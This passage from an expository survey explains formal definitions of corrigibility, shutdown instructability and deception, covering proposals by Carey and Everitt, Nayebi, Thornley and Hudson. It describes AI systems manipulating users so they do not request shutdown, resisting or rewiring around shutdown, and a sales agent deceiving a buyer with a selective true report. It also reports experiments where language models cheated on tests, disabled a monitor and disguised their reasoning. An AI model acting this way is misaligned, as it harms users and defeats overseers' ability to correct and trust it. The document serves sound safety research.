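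In the chatbot example, Carey and Everitt specify every function. Let L = 1 for the half of users who want to talk and L = 0 for the rest. The chatbot chooses M = 1 to manipulate or M = 0 to refrain. The user's request is H = L without manipulation and H = 1 − L with it, so manipulation makes people ask for the opposite of what they want. The chatbot then chooses S, and the payoffs are again 0 for shutdown and +1 or −1 for continuing.

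### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Obedience, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, doesn't protect people by itself. Suppose the chatbot manipulates everyone and then does exactly what they ask. People who want to talk ask it to stop and get 0, while people who want to stop ask it to continue and get −1, so the average is −½.

The other two conditions compare what happens with what shutdown would have brought. Write U₀ for the human's utility under the intervention do(S = 0), and x for the values of the variables that feed into the request, which represent the information the human has. Carey and Everitt call the human vigilant if, for the x that occurs,

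E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x] implies H = 0.

The left-hand side is what the human can expect given the AI's actual policy. A vigilant human must request shutdown whenever that is worse than stopping, and may also request it unnecessarily. A policy "ensures vigilance" if the human is vigilant with probability 1 under it. The obedient manipulator fails this test because it talks the people it harms out of asking it to stop.

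Caution requires E[U₀] ≥ 0, so that shutting the system down does not leave the human worse off on average than the neutral level of 0. Without this requirement, an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey's example, in a comment on *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023), is an AI that juggles dynamite. Once the sticks are in the air, an attentive human may prefer to let it continue.

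A policy is shutdown instructable if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. Weak shutdown instructability relaxes only the first condition, requiring obedience "on distribution", to requests that actually arise. Full instructability implies the weak form. The converse fails for a version of the flattering chatbot that everyone really enjoys. Its users are vigilant because they have no reason to stop it, and shutting it down would leave them no worse off than the neutral level.

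An AI that always shuts down immediately is fully instructable as long as shutdown is harmless. It obeys every request to stop, and vigilance holds automatically because the human never does worse than under shutdown. The definition allows this trivial case because nothing in it corresponds to the fifth desideratum.

### Why instructability implies benefit

The main result, Proposition 6, is that every shutdown-instructable policy is beneficial, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. The proof sorts cases by x:

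1. Take any x for which letting the AI proceed is at least as good as shutdown. Then E[U | x] ≥ E[U₀ | x].
2. Take any other x. A vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient AI complies, so the human gets exactly what shutdown brings, and E[U | x] = E[U₀ | x].
3. The policy therefore does at least as well as shutdown for every x. Averaging over x gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀].
4. By caution, E[U₀] ≥ 0, so E[U] ≥ 0.

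Step 2 uses obedience only for requests that the human actually makes, so weak instructability is enough. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes the result as a guarantee that the AI will not harm its overseer. The guarantee holds only on average, so an instructable policy can still turn out badly for a particular person who had no way of knowing that they should stop it.

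None of the three conditions can be dropped. The obedient manipulator shows that vigilance is necessary, since it is obedient and cautious but scores −½. A chatbot that never manipulates but always does the opposite of what people ask also scores −½. Its users are vigilant and shutdown is harmless, so only obedience is missing. Caution is necessary because an obedient AI might harm the human by 1 while it runs and by 2 if switched off. A vigilant human need not switch it off, and the score is then −1.

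Obedience is also easier to test than vigilance or caution, which depend on the human's values, U. Carey and Everitt concede that this dependence is awkward, because designers who knew U could build an AI that maximizes it and would have much less need for a stop button. The proposition therefore gives designers a precise target but no way to confirm that they have reached it.

### Shutdown alignment

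Instructability depends on a human who is always watching. An alternative is an AI that works out for itself when it should stop. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown aligned if, for every x that can occur,

E[U | x] < E[U₀ | x] implies P(S = 0 | x) = 1.

This is the vigilance condition with "the human requests shutdown" replaced by "the AI shuts down". If the AI is certain to shut down given x, then U and U₀ are the same, and the first inequality cannot hold. A policy is therefore shutdown aligned exactly when it does at least as well as shutdown for every x.

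That is step 3 of the proof above, so every shutdown-instructable policy is shutdown aligned (Proposition 9). Caution supplies step 4, so every cautious, shutdown-aligned policy is beneficial (Proposition 8). Shutdown alignment isn't enough without caution, as shown by the AI that lowers utility by 1 if it runs and by 2 if it is switched off.

A shutdown-aligned policy need not be obedient. Consider a chatbot that manipulates people and then inverts their requests. People who want to talk ask it to stop, and it continues. People who want to stop ask it to continue, and it shuts down. The two reversals cancel out, everyone gets what they want, and the score is ½, the same as for a chatbot that respects people and obeys them. Carey and Everitt use these two policies as their main examples, and the other two combinations follow from the same functions:

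| Policy | Obedient | Ensures vigilance | Shutdown aligned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | yes | yes | yes | ½ |
| Manipulate and invert | no | yes | yes | ½ |
| Manipulate and obey | yes | no | no | −½ |
| Respect and invert | no | yes | no | −½ |

All four policies are cautious, because shutdown always has utility 0. The second one ensures vigilance even though it has scrambled everyone's requests, because vigilance requires a request only when the AI's actual policy would do worse than shutdown, and this policy never does.

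Theorem 10 gives four conditions under which a shutdown-aligned policy is also weakly shutdown instructable:

- (a) The AI does not always shut down.
- (b) D₂ determines whether shutdown happens.
- (c) The AI is uncertain about the human's values. If the human is ever non-vigilant or ever requests shutdown, then every observation the AI can make leaves some chance that shutdown is the better option.
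- (d) The AI is cautious.

The proof starts with a policy that meets (a) to (c) but either fails to ensure vigilance or sometimes ignores a request. By (c), shutdown might be better whatever the AI has observed. By (a) and (b), the AI keeps running after at least one observation. It therefore sometimes runs when shutdown is better, which means it isn't shutdown aligned.

This implication is conditional, and (c) makes it very narrow. If anyone ever requests shutdown, (c) covers every observation, including a sincere request to carry on. The same argument also excludes aligned policies that obey every shutdown request, if they ever receive one. Together, the conditions leave only aligned policies under which nobody requests shutdown, and these are obedient on distribution because they have no requests to disobey. The respect-and-obey chatbot fails (c), since an unmanipulated request to continue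 leaves no doubt about what the person wants.

A narrower version of (c) would be more useful. Suppose that whenever the AI receives a request to stop, there is some chance that continuing would be worse than stopping. If the AI always stops when continuing would be worse, it must stop on every request, because it cannot tell those cases from the others. This argument does not apply to the manipulate-and-invert chatbot, which reversed the request and so can infer from H = 0 that the person wants to talk.

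### What happens if the human changes their mind

Two of the chatbots score ½, but most people would prefer the one that doesn't manipulate them. Alexander Turner proposed a test that separates the two, called non-obstruction, which checks whether the AI would have got in the way if the human had wanted something else. He suggested that non-obstruction is the underlying reason for wanting corrigible systems, and Michael Dennis suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve it.

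Carey and Everitt formalized these suggestions in a theorem. A policy "weakly outperforms shutdown" if E[U] ≥ E[U₀]. A change of mind replaces the function for U with one that reflects the new values, and may also replace the function for H, since people who want different things may make different requests. A policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if it weakly outperforms shutdown after each of them.

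Some changes would cause any AI that relies on instructions to fail. For example, the human might come to hate the conversation and also stop paying attention. Theorem 14 therefore covers only vigilance-preserving changes, meaning that the human remains vigilant wherever they were vigilant before the change. It states that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every such change.

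The left-to-right direction of the proof reuses the earlier argument. The human remains vigilant by assumption. The AI remains obedient because do(H = 0) overrides whatever function H now has, and U comes after S in the causal chain, so it can't affect S. Steps 1 to 3 of the proof of Proposition 6 then show that the policy weakly outperforms shutdown.

From right to left, the proof takes a policy that lacks one of the two properties and constructs a change of mind in the human that makes the policy do worse than shutdown. If the AI might ignore a request in some situation, the proof has the human request shutdown there and dislike being ignored enough that the policy does worse. This change is allowed because extra requests never make a human less vigilant. If the policy instead fails to ensure vigilance, the proof adds a huge loss whenever the AI keeps running in a situation where the human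 ought to have stopped it.

The humans in this proof are as contrived as the cryptographers' witnesses and support the same kind of conclusion. If we know only that a policy sometimes disobeys or sometimes leaves the human non-vigilant, we can't rule out that a change of mind would leave the human worse off than shutdown. Carey and Everitt use this to justify their strict definition, which requires obedience even to requests that never arise.

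The theorem only partly confirms Dennis's suggestion, because non-obstruction doesn't require caution. An AI that has made itself indispensable can be non-obstructive, since the test compares it with a shutdown that it has made harmful.

Shutdown alignment does not imply non-obstruction (Proposition 15). The counterexample is the manipulate-and-invert chatbot, in the case where people stop caring about the conversation and just want the chatbot to obey. Carey and Everitt report a score of −1 for its policy and 0 for shutdown, which is what we get if being obeyed is worth +1 and being disobeyed −1. This chatbot always does the opposite of what people ask, so it always earns −1. Under a permanent shutdown, the half who ask it to stop get +1 and the half who ask it to continue get −1, for an average of 0. This change in what people want is vigilance-preserving, because the only people who would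 now do better under shutdown are those who ask for it. The respect-and-obey chatbot scores +1 under the same change.

The inverting chatbot was aligned only with the values people had at first, and its behaviour doesn't change when those values do. Shutdown-aligned policies might always be non-obstructive under some other restricted set of changes. Even so, they would have no advantage over instructable policies, because every instructable policy is shutdown aligned (Proposition 9) and so would also be non-obstructive under those changes.

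### Two meanings of "corrigible"

Proposition 6 and Nayebi's result that corrigibility and benefit are independent can both be right because they concern different properties. They seem to conflict because Carey and Everitt offer instructability as a variant of corrigibility.

Instructability matches most of the informal criteria from 2015. Obedience covers the first criterion by guaranteeing shutdown on request. It also requires the request to take effect, which Carey and Everitt match with the criterion about repairing safety measures. The fourth criterion is covered because S = 0 includes shutting down subagents.

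The definitions differ on manipulation. The 2015 criterion forbids any attempt at it, whatever the consequences. A cautious AI that ensures vigilance can't use threats or deception to avoid a shutdown that the human needs, but it may manipulate people in other ways if it does enough good at the same time. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer while manipulating a human into giving it more computing power. Such an AI could even manipulate someone into being vigilant. Formalizing the 2015 ban directly would probably require a definition of intent, and testers would have to look inside the AI to check it.

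The other difference is that the 2015 criteria describe the agent, while instructability is a joint property of an AI and a particular human. The same AI can therefore be instructable with an attentive user but not with a careless one.

Nayebi restates the five formal desiderata as conditions on the agent and studies them in a one-round game. An assistant has an action in mind. It can disable the off switch and act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to reply ON or OFF. The human's payoff is u_a if the action goes ahead and u_o if it doesn't. With only one round there are no successors to consider, so he leaves out the fourth desideratum. The independence result, his Proposition 2, needs a witness in each direction:

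- **Corrigible but not beneficial.** Let u_a = −2 and u_o = −1, and let the overseer always reply ON without thinking. The assistant waits, sends only truthful messages and acts when it gets permission. It meets the four remaining desiderata, and the human's expected payoff is −2.
- **Beneficial but not corrigible.** Let u_a be a small positive number ε and let u_o = 0. The assistant disables the switch and acts without asking. The human's expected payoff is ε, but the assistant has taken away the means of stopping it.

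The first witness does not contradict Proposition 6, because the assistant and overseer together are not shutdown instructable. The overseer is not vigilant, since a vigilant overseer would have replied OFF to an action worse than shutdown. Caution also fails, because shutdown itself has a payoff of −1. Making the overseer vigilant and changing nothing else would raise the payoff from −2 to −1, which is still negative.

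Breaking just one of these conditions would have been enough. With u_a = −1 and u_o = 0, shutdown is harmless and the inattentive overseer alone causes the loss. With u_a = −1 and u_o = −2, a vigilant overseer rightly allows the action, but the payoff is still −1 because the assistant isn't cautious.

Nayebi's Proposition 3 also confirms the diagnosis. The assistant he designs always waits for the human, so it meets the obedience condition. If the overseer is also vigilant and shutdown has a non-negative expected payoff, the pair is shutdown instructable, and Proposition 6 applies. Corrigibility in his sense therefore provides only the agent's part of the guarantee. The rest depends on the human and the situation, so even an agent that meets the desiderata perfectly can't make up for an overseer who always says yes.

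Neither corrigibility in this sense nor instructability implies the other. The assistant with the inattentive overseer is corrigible but not instructable. An AI that always switches itself off is instructable when shutdown is harmless, but it is not corrigible because it never pursues its task, which violates the fifth desideratum.

### The graph in words

Five properties of policies in a shutdown problem can go on one graph: full instructability, weak instructability, non-obstruction under every vigilance-preserving change, shutdown alignment and benefit. Full instructability is at the top, with arrows down to weak instructability and to non-obstruction. Each of those has an arrow to shutdown alignment. Weak instructability has another arrow, to benefit. Following the arrows gives every implication:

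| Definition | Other definitions it implies |
|---|---|
| Full instructability | all four |
| Weak instructability | shutdown alignment, benefit |
| Non-obstruction | shutdown alignment |
| Shutdown alignment | none |
| Benefit | none |

Carey and Everitt state or prove the four implications in the first row, though they derive non-obstruction from its equivalence with obedience and vigilance. The other three follow from the steps of their proofs, which derive alignment without assuming full obedience or caution, and benefit without assuming full obedience.

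That makes seven implications among 20 ordered pairs. Four witnesses settle the other 13:

- The chatbot that everyone enjoys, and that would ignore a request to stop, is weakly instructable. It is obstructive, because it isn't obedient.
- The AI that costs 1 to run and 2 to switch off is non-obstructive but not beneficial.
- The manipulate-and-invert chatbot is shutdown aligned, but it is neither weakly instructable nor non-obstructive.
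- A chatbot that never manipulates and never stops scores 0, so it is beneficial. It isn't shutdown aligned, because it keeps talking to people who want it to stop.

Carey and Everitt prove that the third of these chatbots is obstructive. The remaining separations follow from their definitions, either directly or by combining the witnesses with the implications. For instance, the second witness is non-obstructive but not beneficial, and weak instructability implies benefit, so non-obstruction doesn't imply weak instructability.

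A non-obstructive policy that is also cautious is fully instructable, and a shutdown-aligned policy that is also cautious is beneficial. Theorem 10 shows that shutdown alignment implies weak instructability under certain conditions, but those conditions exclude any policy under which someone asks the AI to stop.

Nayebi's definition of corrigibility is separate from the five. Without further conditions, it neither implies benefit or full instructability nor follows from either. For the assistant he designs, corrigibility implies full instructability, and therefore benefit, if the overseer is vigilant and shutdown is harmless.

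## Corrigibility defined by goals and incentives

Obedience, vigilance and caution describe what a policy does and what follows from it. The five formal desiderata from 2015 concern what an agent's utility function gives it an incentive to do. The informal criterion against attempts to manipulate people concerns what the agent intends.

An agent's behavior, incentives and intentions don't always match. A robot that can't reach its off switch may be perfectly obedient even though its goal gives it a strong reason to disable the switch. A robot with no reason to block a shutdown request may still block one by accident, for example by parking on the cable that carries it. An agent can also have an incentive without the matching intention, because it won't form an intention to do something if it fails to notice the reason for doing it.

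To compare a definition about goals with one about behaviour, we need an assumption that connects them. The usual one is that the agent acts optimally for its goal. This may not be enough, because one goal can have several optimal policies, and some may obey while others don't.

### Making an agent indifferent to the button

An early incentive-based method, utility indifference, compensates the agent for shutting down. The agent has a normal reward R_N for its task and a separate reward R_S for the case where someone asks it to stop. In that case it also receives a payment equal to the difference between what it would expect from carrying on and what it expects from stopping. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. If a request comes with probability p, the agent expects

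(1 − p) · 10 + p · (0 + 10) = 10.

The probability p has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by making a request more or less likely. But it now plans as though no request will ever come, so it has no reason to maintain equipment that only matters during a shutdown, or to avoid building subagents that ignore commands.

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor described in 2016, fixes this by having the agent maximize

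E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)].

The agent plans for one world in which an intervention sets the request to "continue" and another in which it sets the request to "stop". The agent cannot change the weight of either world, so it has no reason to influence the request, but it has a reason to stay able to obey.

Carey and Everitt proved that these two methods, and two others, imply their behavioural definitions under certain conditions (Propositions 16 to 19). In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the AI maximizes the human's utility U while learning about it from what the human does. In constrained optimisation, the AI maximizes some other reward but may use only fully instructable policies.

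| Method | Behaviour | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | weak instructability | planning as though no request will come leaves the human vigilant |
| Causal indifference | full instructability | the optimal policies ensure vigilance and are cautious |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | shutdown alignment | the AI can work out the human's values with certainty |
| Constrained optimisation | full instructability | a fully instructable policy exists |

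Utility indifference also requires that obeying remain possible whatever the agent did first, that both requests have positive probability, and that shutdown always be harmless. Causal indifference only requires that some obedient policy exist. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning requires that the AI control its own shutdown and know what the human knows, and that the human never ask for an unnecessary shutdown.

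The proof for causal indifference shows that a large enough penalty produces obedience. Its main assumption is vigilance, which nothing in the method produces. Let R_S be −k if the AI fails to shut down and 0 if it succeeds, and let η be the largest absolute value the expected normal reward can take. A policy that disobeys with probability q scores at most η − kq. If k is greater than 2η/q, this score is below −η, while an obedient policy scores at least −η. The model has finitely many policies, so a single large enough k makes every disobedient policy score below every obedient one.

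Carey and Everitt also show that this assumption can fail. In their example, manipulating a person earns the AI extra reward and sometimes stops someone who wants a shutdown from asking for one. Under both indifference methods, the AI manipulates the person and then obeys, which gives the person an expected utility of −¼, worse than shutdown. The AI has no incentive to influence the request. It manipulates the person for the extra reward, and any missing request is a side effect.

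Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can fail because of a wrong belief. In one example, the AI manipulates a person in a way that scrambles their instructions, confident that it can decode them. If it is wrong about how the scrambling works, the person gets −⅔ instead of the ⅔ they would have got from an AI that left them alone and obeyed. Theorem 10 usually can't be used to derive weak instructability from this method's shutdown alignment, because the theorem requires uncertainty about the human's values and Proposition 18 requires certainty.

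### Learning as if interruptions never happen

Indifference methods change the reward of an agent that plans ahead. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) considers agents that learn by trial and error. In its example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, someone has to shut it down and bring it in. The robot may learn to stay inside because it treats the interruptions as part of the task.

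Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy. After someone presses the button, the agent switches to an interruption policy with probability θ and otherwise follows its usual "base" policy. Roughly, a base policy is safely interruptible if, for any pattern of interruptions, θ can rise towards 1 over time while the base policy ends up doing as well as the best uninterrupted policy would from the same situations.

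An agent that takes interruptions into account when it plans can fail this test. Suppose an agent can earn 1 per step by passing through a place where people may interrupt it, or 0.9 per step by avoiding that place. Each step counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, passing through is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 and avoiding the place is worth 1.8. If interruptions are likely enough, the value of passing through drops to 1.75 or less, so the agent always avoids the place and stays 0.2 short of the uninterrupted optimum forever.

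Two standard learning algorithms differ in the same way. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best available next action, so interruptions don't bias it in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong prove that it is safely interruptible. Sarsa uses the next action the agent actually takes, which an interruption may have forced, so it needs a modification to be safely interruptible.

Safe interruptibility doesn't imply obedience as Carey and Everitt define it. θ must stay below 1 for a while so that the learner can explore, and during that time the learner may carry on after a press, which obedience rules out.

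### Agents with no preference about when they stop

A theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024 suggests another approach. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the theorem's six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it doesn't care in itself whether it tampered with the shutdown button. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects if the button isn't pressed to what it expects if it is will reliably prevent the press. An agent with the opposite preference will press the button itself. Thorstad notes that one could respond by rejecting the assumption about tampering. Thornley's response is to design agents that have no preference between what they expect with a press and without one.

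Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the time until shutdown. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

An agent that chose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown would be no use to anyone. Thornley replies that a competent agent never chooses between fixed lengths, because every option leaves some chance of every length. The proof then has three steps:

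1. With three further conditions, the agent also lacks preferences between lotteries that share no possible length.
2. A competent agent doesn't pay to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them. (Someone who likes all the flavours equally won't bribe the ice-cream seller to rig a prize wheel.) The agent is therefore "neutral": it never pays to shift probability between lengths.
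3. With one more condition, a neutral agent never resists shutdown when resisting is costly.

Suppose an agent cares only about paperclips:

| | Total if it stops early | Total if it stops late | Chance of stopping late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown because it expects 0.1 · 0 + 0.9 · 2 = 1.8 paperclips from resisting and only 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 3 = 1.2 from allowing shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options one length at a time, and it allows shutdown because doing so is better at both lengths.

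The condition that resisting is costly matters. If manipulating someone pays off before any shutdown could happen, as it might in Carey and Everitt's example, manipulation is better at every length, so a neutral agent will manipulate. Neutrality therefore doesn't imply that the agent ensures vigilance.

Critics also worry about performance. A July 2026 revision aims for an agent that maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Thornley argues that such an agent can still be useful. But it may give up a lot in the likely case to prepare for an unlikely one. Thorstad argues that solutions of this kind greatly reduce performance.

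### Corrigible goals

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, makes the same complaint about Thornley's proposal, and claims to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one at no cost. A goal here is a reward function R together with a discount factor γ, which sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. Shutdown counts as one kind of update to the goal. Hudson defines three properties:

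- A goal is **corrigible** if the agent's set of optimal actions would stay the same were its goal guaranteed to survive updates sent through designated channels.
- It is **interruptible** if, in addition, the possibility that an update cuts an action short never changes the optimal actions.
- It is **recursively corrigible** if it is corrigible and any agents it gives reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals.

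The first definition detects agents that make an extra effort to protect their goals, since a guarantee would make that effort pointless. But it doesn't imply obedience, even for an agent that acts optimally, because it detects refusal only when refusing serves some further end. For example, suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 for refusing an update and 0 for accepting it, with γ = 0. Refusing is optimal with or without the guarantee, so the goal is corrigible by the formal definition, and interruptible too, yet the agent refuses every update.

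Hudson's construction avoids this problem because it rewards acceptance directly. His example is an agent that has to cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request on the way to a target. A button elsewhere turns the requests off. If designers forbid the agent to refuse requests, it detours to the button. If they reward it for shutting down, it hangs around the tile to trigger a request. The transformation works as follows:

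1. Let the agent refuse updates for free. A costly detour to the button is then no longer worthwhile.
2. Set γ to 0, so that the agent cares only about its immediate reward.
3. Make that reward the agent's own estimate of how well the action would serve the original goal if it refused updates, whether or not it actually refuses.
4. Add a small bonus δ for accepting updates.
5. Pay the reward when the agent selects the action, before it carries the action out.

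With some made-up values and δ = 1, the result looks like this:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept | 1 | 11 |
| Push the button first, refuse | 8 | 8 |
| Push the button first, accept | 8 | 9 |

The best action is now to go straight to the target and accept any request.

Theorem 3.1 states that the new goal is corrigible if the original is "basic", meaning that it places no value in itself on which goal the agent has. The new agent also does as well by the original goal as the old one, up to the first update request. This second part assumes that the same action has the same results whichever goal the agent has, which would fail if people treated corrigible agents differently. (Hudson expects that they would be more cooperative.)

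An agent that acts optimally for a transformed goal is obedient if shutdown requests arrive through a designated channel and accepting one is enough to shut the agent down. Because the bonus applies in every situation, the agent obeys even requests that would never normally arise. Whether it is vigilant and cautious depends on the original goal, as Hudson acknowledges. If manipulating people serves that goal, the transformed agent will still manipulate them.

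### Hudson's experiments

Hudson tested the transformation in a small gridworld with two shutdown tiles, only one of which was a designated channel. He trained each type of agent 64 times. When the designated tile was active, the transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of runs in one setting and 92% in the other. The tile sent a request only 90% of the time, so these rates are about as high as possible. None of the other four types exceeded 10%. One of them could not refuse a request that reached it, but with only the designated tile active, it pushed the button to turn requests off in 80% of runs. In a second gridworld, where agents picked fruit, simply giving them a large reward for updates worked nearly as well as the transformation.

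He also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat.

| | Told to pass the tests | Also told they can disable the monitor | Given the transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
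| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models cheated as often as before but almost entirely stopped trying to avoid getting caught, as the theory predicts for an agent whose original goal is to pass the tests. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it shows that models can follow a description of such a goal. Hudson leaves it to further experiments to test whether training would give them the goal itself.

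### Does an impossibility theorem rule this out?

Nayebi proves in Proposition 1 that no single reward function can make an agent that maximizes the discounted sum of rewards meet all five desiderata from 2015 across a certain class of problems. This seems to contradict Hudson's result. Hudson claims to meet four of the five, and to meet the remaining one, about successors, with an extension of the method.

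Each of Nayebi's problems has a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 and three special elements. The action OFF shuts the agent down, after which its reward is always 0. The action REWIRE replaces the agent's rewards with a constant r̄ that is more than twice the largest ordinary reward. The third element is a set of catastrophic states that people would hate but to which the reward function gives positive reward.

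The proof shows that the agent goes wrong in three ways. It won't choose OFF if it expects a positive total reward from continuing. REWIRE is worth r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1 − γ), more than the agent could get by doing its task, so it rewires itself. And if a valuable enough resource lies beyond a catastrophic state, the agent goes through that state to reach the resource.

Hudson's agent has γ = 0, so it falls outside the proposition. But γ = 0 alone doesn't remove the incentive to rewire, because Nayebi counts the replacement reward from the moment of rewiring, so the sum above is still r̄. The transformed agent lacks this incentive because in step 5 it receives its reward before it acts, so rewiring can't increase that reward. Shutdown doesn't reduce its reward either, because step 3 scores every action as though the agent had refused, an option that Nayebi's problems don't include.

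The two results are therefore compatible, but the transformation doesn't solve all the problems that Nayebi raises. Suppose the original goal is to maximize the reading on a sensor, and REWIRE tampers with the sensor. Both the original and the transformed goal then favour tampering, since they rank actions in the same order. The same is true of catastrophes that the original goal scores as positive. Theorem 3.1 still holds in these cases, but it guarantees only that the agent will accept correction and serve the original goal as well as before, so someone has to notice the problem and send an update in time.

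Nayebi's own design doesn't overcome REWIRE either. It adds up five separate rewards and gives deference to humans so much weight that gains on the task can't outweigh it. But the weighted sum is still a single number, so a large enough r̄ would exceed it. His proof for the multi-round case assumes that the reward in each round stays within a fixed bound, which excludes an action like REWIRE.

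## Truthfulness, honesty and non-deception

One of the five rewards in Nayebi's design is +1 if every message the assistant sends is true and −1 if any is false. A message can describe the state of the world, which the assistant can't see directly, or the assistant's own observation. It is true if it fits the actual state and observation.

This reward does not depend on the assistant's beliefs. Suppose the assistant is 99% sure that a valve is closed. Saying "the valve is closed" has an expected reward of 0.99 · 1 + 0.01 · (−1) = 0.98. Saying "my sensor reads closed" is certain to earn 1, and so is silence, because an assistant that sends no messages sends no false ones. On this reward alone, the assistant does best if it never passes on a well-founded guess, and a silent assistant satisfies the definition trivially.

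Other definitions bring in what the speaker believes, what the listener comes to believe, or both.

### Statements, beliefs and facts

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- A truthful system states S only if S is true.
- An honest system states S only if it believes S.
- An undeluded system believes S only if S is true.

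In practice, they allow a truthful system to make rare errors, but they think complete honesty may be achievable. They also note that a system that has no beliefs and never speaks is truthful, honest and non-deceptive.

The best-guess definition of honesty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* can classify an answer as honest when the definition in *Truthful AI* would not. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 40% chance of sun, 30% of rain and 30% of fog. "Sunny" is honest under the best-guess definition because the agent considers it the most likely option. Under the *Truthful AI* definition, it is dishonest if believing something requires thinking it more likely than not. The first paper treats a question as a request for the agent's best guess, and an agent that said "my best guess is sunny" would be honest under both definitions.

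The same paper uses a football referee to separate honesty from truthfulness. He relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly report that a player is offside and he repeats it, he is honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but thinks someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report and gets the decision wrong. He is honest too, but unlike the first referee, he had all the information he needed and misunderstood it.

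For the reverse separation, suppose a referee who wants to cheat one of the teams calls a player offside while believing he is onside, and the player happens to be offside. The call is truthful but not honest, because the referee believed it was false.

Evans and colleagues say that a fully truthful system is "almost guaranteed" to be honest, which is plausible because a dishonest system is unlikely to keep saying true things by luck. But a dishonest system can also be reliably truthful if two errors always cancel out. Suppose a referee wrongly thinks that his perfect linesmen always report the opposite of what they see, and he always announces the opposite of what he believes. Every call he makes then repeats the linesmen's report, so he is always truthful even though he is never honest. The manipulate-and-invert chatbot gave everyone what they wanted in much the same way.

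### Deception

Honesty and truthfulness don't depend on the listener, but deception does. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined it for causal games, which are causal models with several decision-makers, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. It rests on two others that refer only to behaviour. An agent believes a proposition φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if it would have been willing to choose a different policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. A speaker S then deceives a target T about φ if:

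1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

Their example is a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its type and chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the opponent attacks only if it sees a retreat.

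When the signaller is weak, defending gets it 2, while retreating would provoke an attack and get it only 1. The opponent holds back, as it would from a signaller it knew to be strong, so it falsely believes the signaller is strong. If the opponent were certain to hold back, the weak signaller would retreat and get 3, so it defends to prevent the attack. The signaller doesn't believe it is strong. All three conditions hold, so the signaller has deceived its opponent without making a statement.

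Because the definition refers only to behaviour, a program can check whether a policy is deceptive. Sahbane and colleagues wrote one that tests every setting of a small game, and used it during training to reject deceptive policies. They compared this with training that ignores the signaller's influence on the other player. In a second game, where the signaller could earn rewards only through that influence, ignoring it prevented deception but left the signaller with nothing to learn, whereas the agent trained with the checker learned the best honest policy. Testing every setting may be impractical in larger games.

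### A true report that misleads

Suppose a machine is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound machine passes each pressure test with probability 0.8, and a faulty one with probability 0.4. An AI sales agent has the results of three tests, one pass and two failures. The agent tells a buyer, "The machine passed a pressure test."

The buyer assumes there was only one test. A pass is twice as likely from a sound machine as from a faulty one, so his odds that the machine is sound rise from 1:1 to 2:1, and his probability from 50% to 67%. The agent also knows about the two failures. A failure is three times as likely from a faulty machine (0.6 against 0.2), so each one divides the odds by three, which leaves the agent with odds of 2:9, a probability of about 18%.

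The buyer will buy the machine if he is at least 60% sure it is sound, so he buys it, and it turns out to be faulty. The agent's report was truthful because it was true, and honest because the agent believed it. It was also deceptive, because it led the buyer to act as though the machine were sound, which the agent did not believe, and the agent intended this. It chose its words to cause the sale, since it would have been just as willing to show him all three results if the sale had been certain.

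The same sentence would not deceive a better-informed buyer, who knows that there were three tests and that the agent mentions a pass whenever there is one. He learns only that the machine passed at least once, which has probability 1 − 0.2³ = 0.992 if it is sound and 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784 if it is faulty. His probability that the machine is sound rises only to 0.992 / (0.992 + 0.784), or about 56%, and he doesn't buy. Non-deception, like shutdown instructability, depends on the human as well as the AI.

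The selective report and two of the referees show how the three properties relate:

| Case | Truthful | Honest | Non-deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The referee's sincere mistake | no | yes | yes |
| The lucky lie | yes | no | yes |
| The selective report | yes | yes | no |

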